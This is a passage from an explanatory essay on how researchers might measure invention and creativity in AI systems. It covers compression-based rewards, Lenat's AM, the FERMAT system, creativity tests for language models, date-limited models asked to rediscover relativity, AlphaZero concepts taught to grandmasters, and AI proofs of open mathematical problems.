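Stephen Muggleton and Wray Buntine described an early system of this kind in *Machine Invention of First-Order Predicates by Inverting Resolution* (1988). In *Knowledge Refactoring for Inductive Program Synthesis* (2021), Sebastijan Dumančić, Tias Guns and Andrew Cropper tested whether such inventions help with later learning. Their system shortened a learner's existing knowledge by introducing new predicates. On text-editing and Lego-building tasks, this made the learner up to four times as accurate and cut its learning time by up to half.

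The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a system for the improvement itself. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2009), he measured how interesting something is by how much the learner's description of its past observations shrinks when the learner improves:

reward = length under the old method − length under the new method

Suppose a learner needs 900 bits to record what it has seen, then finds a pattern that reduces this to 600. Its reward is 300, the number of bits saved. If its next idea shortens the record only to 590, the reward is 10, and the learner has reason to look elsewhere. Random noise brings no reward because no method shortens it, and a pattern the learner has already mastered brings none because no improvement is left. The lengths come from the learner's own methods, so nobody has to know the data's Kolmogorov complexity. For the same reason, the reward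 measures P-creativity, and the learner is rewarded just as much for finding a pattern that others already know.

### What compression leaves out

Under a compression measure, a concept earns credit only for shortening data that the learner already has. A solver might use the idea of a left identity only once in the ★ puzzle, and naming a pattern that occurs once saves nothing, so a compression measure applied to ★ alone would reject the concept. The name shortens descriptions only when someone also applies it to addition, multiplication and other operations. The measure therefore undervalues the idea of an inventor who foresees those uses.

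Something trivial can also produce a large saving. A legal disclaimer repeated at the foot of 10,000 emails compresses extremely well, but naming it does not help explain the emails.

The starting language matters too, as it did for Feldman's formulas and Kolmogorov complexity. A concept that takes 20 symbols in one language may take two in another, leaving little to invent. The best-known example is AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s to discover mathematics. It began with about 100 elementary concepts, such as sets and lists. According to *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025), it used 243 rules of thumb to decide what to try. AM arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, and conjectured that every whole number above 1 has a unique set of prime factors, but it found little of interest after that.

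In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown explained both the success and the slowdown. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by slightly altering the code. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to a short program often produced another meaningful mathematical concept.

For example, AM had a test for whether two lists are equal. In simplified form, two lists pass if both are empty, or if their first items are equal and the rest of each list passes the same test. Deleting the requirement that the first items be equal leaves a test that any two lists of the same length pass, and "the same length" is close to the idea of a number. In a less suitable programming language, deleting part of a program would usually have produced nonsense.

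AM did make the change and follow it up, but Lisp's designers had unintentionally put the concept of number a single deletion away from the concept of equality. As AM's concepts became more advanced, their programs grew longer and small changes became less productive. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna complained in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984) that Lenat's published account didn't match the program closely enough for readers to tell how it had made its discoveries. It is therefore hard to divide the credit between AM, its language and its author.

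### Formulas for what is interesting

Researchers have recently tried to learn which mathematical ideas are worth pursuing instead of writing the rules by hand. Tsoukalas and colleagues built FERMAT, an environment in which a program creates definitions, makes conjectures and tries to prove them. It has nine ways of making a new definition. One turns "x times z is y" into "there is some z for which x times z is y", which is the concept of divisibility.

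The program uses a scoring formula to choose which concepts to develop further. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write these formulas and repeatedly revise the best ones. They judged each formula by how many of 180 known concepts, conjectures and theorems in number theory it helped the program rediscover in a minute. The table gives the average when the program started with basic arithmetic.

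| How the program chose what to develop | Items rediscovered |
|---|---|
| At random | 4.4 |
| Five hand-written measures, equally weighted | 5.9 |
| Preferring concepts built in few steps | 8.6 |
| Evolved formula | 22.4 |
| Evolved formula with a library of reusable parts | 24.0 |

The evolved formulas did far better than the hand-written ones. The library made no clear difference. Its results varied widely between runs and were slightly worse from two other starting points. The best formulas led the program to powers and prime numbers, but it found at most about an eighth of the list. The list came from a textbook, so a formula got no credit for leading to a good idea that the textbook left out. People also wrote the nine ways of making definitions, so in Wiggins's terms, FERMAT learns to explore its space but can't transform it. Tsoukalas and colleagues described inventing new ways automatically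 as an open problem.

Aksenov and colleagues proposed a more general criterion, arguing that nested definitions compress the mathematics people value better than they compress other valid deductions. Their measurements of Mathlib fit this idea. But the library contains only mathematics that people chose to include, so the measurements alone can't show that people value it because it compresses.

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, compared several measures with mathematicians' choices. Contributors to Mathlib list the main theorems and definitions in each file. Gangloff tested how often each measure ranked a listed item above an unlisted one from the same field, where guessing would give 50%.

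| Evidence used | Theorems | Definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Features visible as soon as the item is written | 78.3% | 60.9% |
| How much later work uses it | 58.1% | 67.7% |
| A language model's rating | 75.9% | 54.9% |

No single feature of a theorem did as well as all of them together. The ratio of proof length to statement length, a popular measure, scored 68.5%. Once the program had the features visible when a theorem is proved, information about its later use added nothing. Much of what makes a theorem stand out is therefore already present at that point.

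The form of a definition, by contrast, was a poor guide to its importance and didn't predict how much people would use it later. The language model that rated the definitions dates from 2024, and a stronger one might do better. Contributors may also list a definition as important because others already use it, which would make use look like better evidence of importance than it is. Still, the result is what one would expect, because a definition has no proof to examine, as a theorem does, and its worth depends on what people do with it. Gangloff suggested that a program exploring mathematics could keep its new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use.

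## How could a test score invention?

A test needs an answer key, and a key can list only answers that somebody has already thought of. Suppose a tester gives a solver the rule a★b = 2a + b and asks for a useful new concept. The key lists "left identity", but the solver proposes the difference between a★b and b★a. That difference is always a − b, so anyone who knows that 2★6 = 10 can find 6★2 by subtracting 2 − 6, or −4, from 10 to get 14. The idea is correct and saves a little work, but the tester would mark it wrong because it isn't in the key. Even if the tester then adds it, the next solver who has an idea the tester hasn't thought of will still earn nothing for it.

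Without an answer key, a grader has to establish that the idea was new, that it is worth having, and that the solver did not get it from someone else. Researchers have tried asking judges to assess the idea, hiding a known idea from the test-taker, teaching the idea to somebody else, and setting unsolved problems.

### Uses for a brick

In the *alternative uses task*, people think of as many new uses as they can for an everyday object, and raters score the answers for originality. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a brick, for which building a house is a typical use and holding down papers is a more creative one. They point out that scores depend on the raters' own sense of what is creative, and that familiarity with an object can look like creativity.

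The *Divergent Association Task* replaces the raters with a calculation. The test-taker lists ten words that are as different in meaning as possible. A computer represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it, and compares all 45 pairs. The score is

100 × (1 − average similarity)

One test asks for ten unrelated words and scores them by how far apart they are in meaning. "Rosemary" and "prickle", for example, are further apart than "shoes" and "soccer". The 26,585 people in Zhuo and colleagues' sample averaged 80.86. Among 35 language models, larger ones scored higher, but each increase in size helped less. The scale may partly explain these shrinking gains, because a list of ten unrelated words is already about as varied as a list can be.

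*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 people with models released up to June 2025. Several models beat the human average, but none matched the average of the top-scoring half of people. The second comparison favoured people, because the researchers selected the best human answers by their scores but averaged all of a model's answers. If human scores follow a bell curve, a model that equalled the average of the top half would outscore about 79% of people. GPT-4's average, at a setting that made its word choices more random, was higher than 72% of human scores.

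A model could score high every time by repeating one good list of ten words, and the models did repeat themselves. The word "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists and "microscope" in 70% of GPT-4's, while people's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. Still, GPT-4 scored higher when its randomness setting made it repeat itself less, so it wasn't simply relying on one memorized list. A more basic objection is that a list of ten unrelated words contains no new concept and doesn't make any problem easier, even though people who score high also tend to be more creative on other tasks.

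The alternative uses task comes closer to measuring invention, since a new use for a brick can at least be useful. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* calls the evidence as of 2026 contradictory. People score higher in some experiments and models in others, probably because the methods differ.

Raters usually see one answer at a time, so they can't tell whether a model gives everybody the same one. In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared 481 sets of uses for a brick or a knife from people with 481 from GPT-5-mini, measuring how far each set strayed from common clusters of ideas. Breaking a brick down to make dye, for example, is far from building things or weighing them down. People strayed further on average. An automatic scorer gave higher originality marks to the human answers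 that strayed most, but slightly lower marks to the model answers that strayed most. Moon and colleagues suggest that models can vary their wording enough to seem original while repeating a narrow set of ideas.

The gap remained when Moon and colleagues took a single set of uses for a brick from each of 66 models, so it didn't arise only because one model answering hundreds of times would repeat itself more than hundreds of people answering once. Raters also judged the human ideas furthest from those of the models to be slightly more original, so the models weren't just leaving out bad ideas.

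Models from different companies are also giving increasingly similar answers. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) gave the alternative uses task to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On a scale where 0 means the same meaning, the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.5 to below 0.4. Some of this may be because the models' styles became more similar, since the researchers compared whole lists of uses rather than separate ideas. A test of novelty therefore has to compare each answer with answers from others, and its results will depend on whose answers it uses.

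Judging value is harder still before anyone has tried the idea. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out research ideas written by either other experts or a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas beforehand and the finished projects afterward. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the changes in the average scores.

| Measure | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
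|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Expert reviewers rated the AI ideas as more effective than the human ones on paper (6.00 to 4.83), but less effective after the experiments (4.13 to 4.78). The study shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but not that the human ideas were better, because the final difference was not statistically significant. The model is now several generations old, but the problem with judging ideas on paper doesn't depend on which model wrote them.

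### Rediscovering relativity

Testers can score invention by checking a system's answer against a past discovery that it has never seen. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would count success as artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing more generally whether systems can rediscover known scientific breakthroughs.

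The cutoff date determines how much a model has left to invent. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that a person in a closed lift can't tell gravity from acceleration. He had also predicted that gravity bends light, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. He still had to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time and find the equations. That was an enormous step, but a model with a cutoff of 1900 would have much more to invent.

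An answer key based on history can also reject a good invention. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published another theory of gravity that was consistent with special relativity. Einstein took it seriously, but it implied that gravity doesn't bend light, and astronomers observed in 1919 that it does. A model that produced Nordström's theory from the physics of 1911 would fail Hassabis's test, even though it had invented something remarkable.

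Independent researcher Michael Hla has tried an even earlier cutoff, training a model on text from before 1900. Zhang (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI make an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?") that Hla described phenomena to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it the thought experiment about the lift. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

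Even a success would have been hard to interpret, because the prompts included part of the answer. Physicists in 1900 knew thousands of facts about light and metals, and a prompt about the photoelectric effect shows the model which one matters. The prompt about the lift reveals even more, since noticing that gravity and acceleration feel the same was one of Einstein's main steps.

Keeping later knowledge out is difficult too. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented a model trained on text from before 1931. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Introducing talkie*, reports that its makers used examples from reference works of the same period to teach the chat version to answer questions. Yet Zhang reports that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly. Libraries misdate some documents, and a modern preface to a Victorian book could be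 enough to introduce later facts.

Researchers look for leaks by measuring the probability a model assigns to descriptions of events. This probability should fall for events after the cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) applies this check to 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, and also tests the models with questions about the events. Such checks can find a general leak, but a model could show no knowledge of the Second World War and still have been trained on one stray page about curved space.

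A cutoff can also remove information about the years before it. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Chinese model whose training text stops at 1840, but whose surprise starts to rise earlier. Most of its Qing dynasty text comes from court chronicles, which end in 1820 because officials didn't compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856. In physics, the choice of language can leave a similar gap. Most of the papers Einstein built on were in German, French or Italian, so a model trained on English text might lack what he knew.

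These models are also small. The 1930 model learned from 260 billion tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion in 2024, nearly 60 times as many. The small models' failures are therefore weak evidence of whether a leading model could make the discovery without knowledge of the last century.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions in general relativity, but could not have come up with the assumptions. They don't follow from earlier premises, and there were too few observations for anyone to find them as a pattern in data. The lack of observations is also an objection to treating discovery as compression. The main unexplained observation was a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and a theory that accounts for it shortens the description of the data by very few bits.

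Einstein had little data and needed something else to guide him, but this does not show that a language model must lack such a guide. He relied partly on principles that can be written in words, such as the principle that the laws of physics take the same form for every observer. A model could in theory propose assumptions that satisfy such principles, work out their consequences and discard the assumptions that fail. Zahavy's claim that language models are structurally incapable of this is stronger than his argument supports.

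According to Zhang, the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave a model abundant data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the systems but came up with a different, wrong law of gravity for each. Mullainathan suggests judging theories by how simple they are and how much they explain, as well as how accurately they predict. A grader using those standards could give Nordström's theory some credit.

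Another approach is to use an ordinary model and disguise the discovery. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, reworded well-known discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms of their fields. This avoids training a new model, but the model may still recognise the idea, and whoever writes the puzzle has already picked out the problem worth solving.

### Teaching grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing itself, without studying any human games. It became much stronger than any person, so it might have found ideas that people had missed. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such ideas.

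Researchers compared lines of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it considered and rejected. They searched for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the two, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. To check that a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose better moves in new positions. To check novelty, they kept concepts that fitted the network's activity in AlphaZero's own games better than its activity in games between people.

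Four leading grandmasters then took part in a three-stage experiment. They chose moves in positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines in those positions, and then chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concept. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first, although some improved much more than others.

The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the puzzles or to AlphaZero's general style. The players also received no explanation in words, so nobody can be sure that they learned the concept the researchers had found. The researchers extracted that concept from AlphaZero, which never presented one itself, so it is hard to say how much of the invention was AlphaZero's and how much was theirs.

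The design still avoids the problem of the answer key. The key contained chess moves, not concepts, so nobody had to foresee the idea that would help. A tester could do the same with ★ by giving half of a class the solver's note about swapping the numbers, then asking everyone to find 6★2 from 2★6 without telling them the rule. If the half with the note does better, the note is useful, whether or not the tester had thought of the idea. The result wouldn't show that the solver invented the idea, because the solver might have read it somewhere.

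### Proofs of open problems

Nobody can have read the solution to an open problem, unless someone has solved it in private. In mathematics, a computer can also check a formal proof exactly, even if nobody knew in advance what the proof would look like. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous problems.

A new result doesn't always need a new concept. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check nearly 2,000 cases. Earlier mathematicians had developed the main ideas, and the proof was famous largely for the amount of checking.

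The ARC Prize team takes a similar view of some of this year's proofs. Faisal reports that the team thinks leading models can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. Its examples are OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. For the fluid problem, Charles Fefferman's official statement of the Navier–Stokes prize problem had set out in 2000 exactly what a proof of breakdown under an outside force would have to show. But we can't judge how much invention the proof required from how precisely the problem was stated.

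Mullainathan gave a different account of another result, from May, when an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to Zhang, he called it real conceptual progress because the system had introduced some small new abstractions instead of relying on brute force. He added that it had also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature and had not made an unexpected leap of Einstein's kind. By this account, the system invented concepts on a small scale, but this is one computer scientist's judgement, and specialists in the field might distinguish new abstractions from clever combinations differently.

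Researchers could look for invention in a formal proof by listing the definitions it adds to existing mathematics and calculating how much longer the proof would be without them. If a new definition takes 40 symbols and the proof uses it 300 times, the formula for naming a pattern shows that it shortens the proof by 40 × 300 − 341, or 11,659 symbols. Some of these definitions would be mere bookkeeping. Gangloff's results suggest that the best sign of an important definition is that other people use it, which may take years to find out.

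It can be just as hard to establish that an invention was independent. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports a dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Checking the proof can't settle the dispute, because a proof doesn't show where its ideas came from.

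### What each method can check

| Method | Novelty | Value | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges rate ideas | By comparison with other answers | As an opinion, until someone tries the idea | Not without the training data |
| A date-limited model rediscovers an idea | Yes, if no later text has leaked | Yes, from the idea's history | Only if the prompts give nothing away |
| People learn AlphaZero's concepts | By comparison with human games | Yes, if learners improve more than a control group | Yes for the play, but researchers extract the concepts |
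| A system solves an open problem | Yes for the result, less clearly for its concepts | Yes for the proof, slowly for its concepts | Only with a full record of prompts and sources |

AlphaZero's independence from human ideas is the easiest to establish because it started from the rules of chess and its own games. A language model learns from what people have written, so a tester can rarely rule out that somebody supplied the idea. Combining methods would help. Researchers could take a concept from a model trained only on text from before a set date and test whether it helps other learners. They could then credit a useful idea that people had overlooked.

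### The plan for ARC-AGI-4

The same problem arises for the next ARC benchmark. When GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 in September, ARC Prize wrote that it was considering how to evaluate "open-ended innovation", as well as AI systems that improve themselves. Faisal reports that ARC Prize now aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to measure what ARC Prize calls the *invention gap*, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. Faisal gives no example task or scoring method.

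A test could keep the exact scoring of ARC-AGI-3 by setting a task that can't be solved within some limit unless the solver invents a helpful concept. In the great-grandparent example, a definition that uses only "mother of" and "father of" takes 32 mentions, so the limit could be 20. A solver who invents "parent of" needs 8, and one who invents "grandparent of" instead needs 18, so both would pass without the grader having to recognise either concept.

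A language model has already learned the word "parent", so the designers would have to use unfamiliar relations. Even then, a model trained on thousands of such tasks could have learned a general method for merging two relations into one. It would pass by applying that method to new material, an ability the earlier ARC tests already measure.
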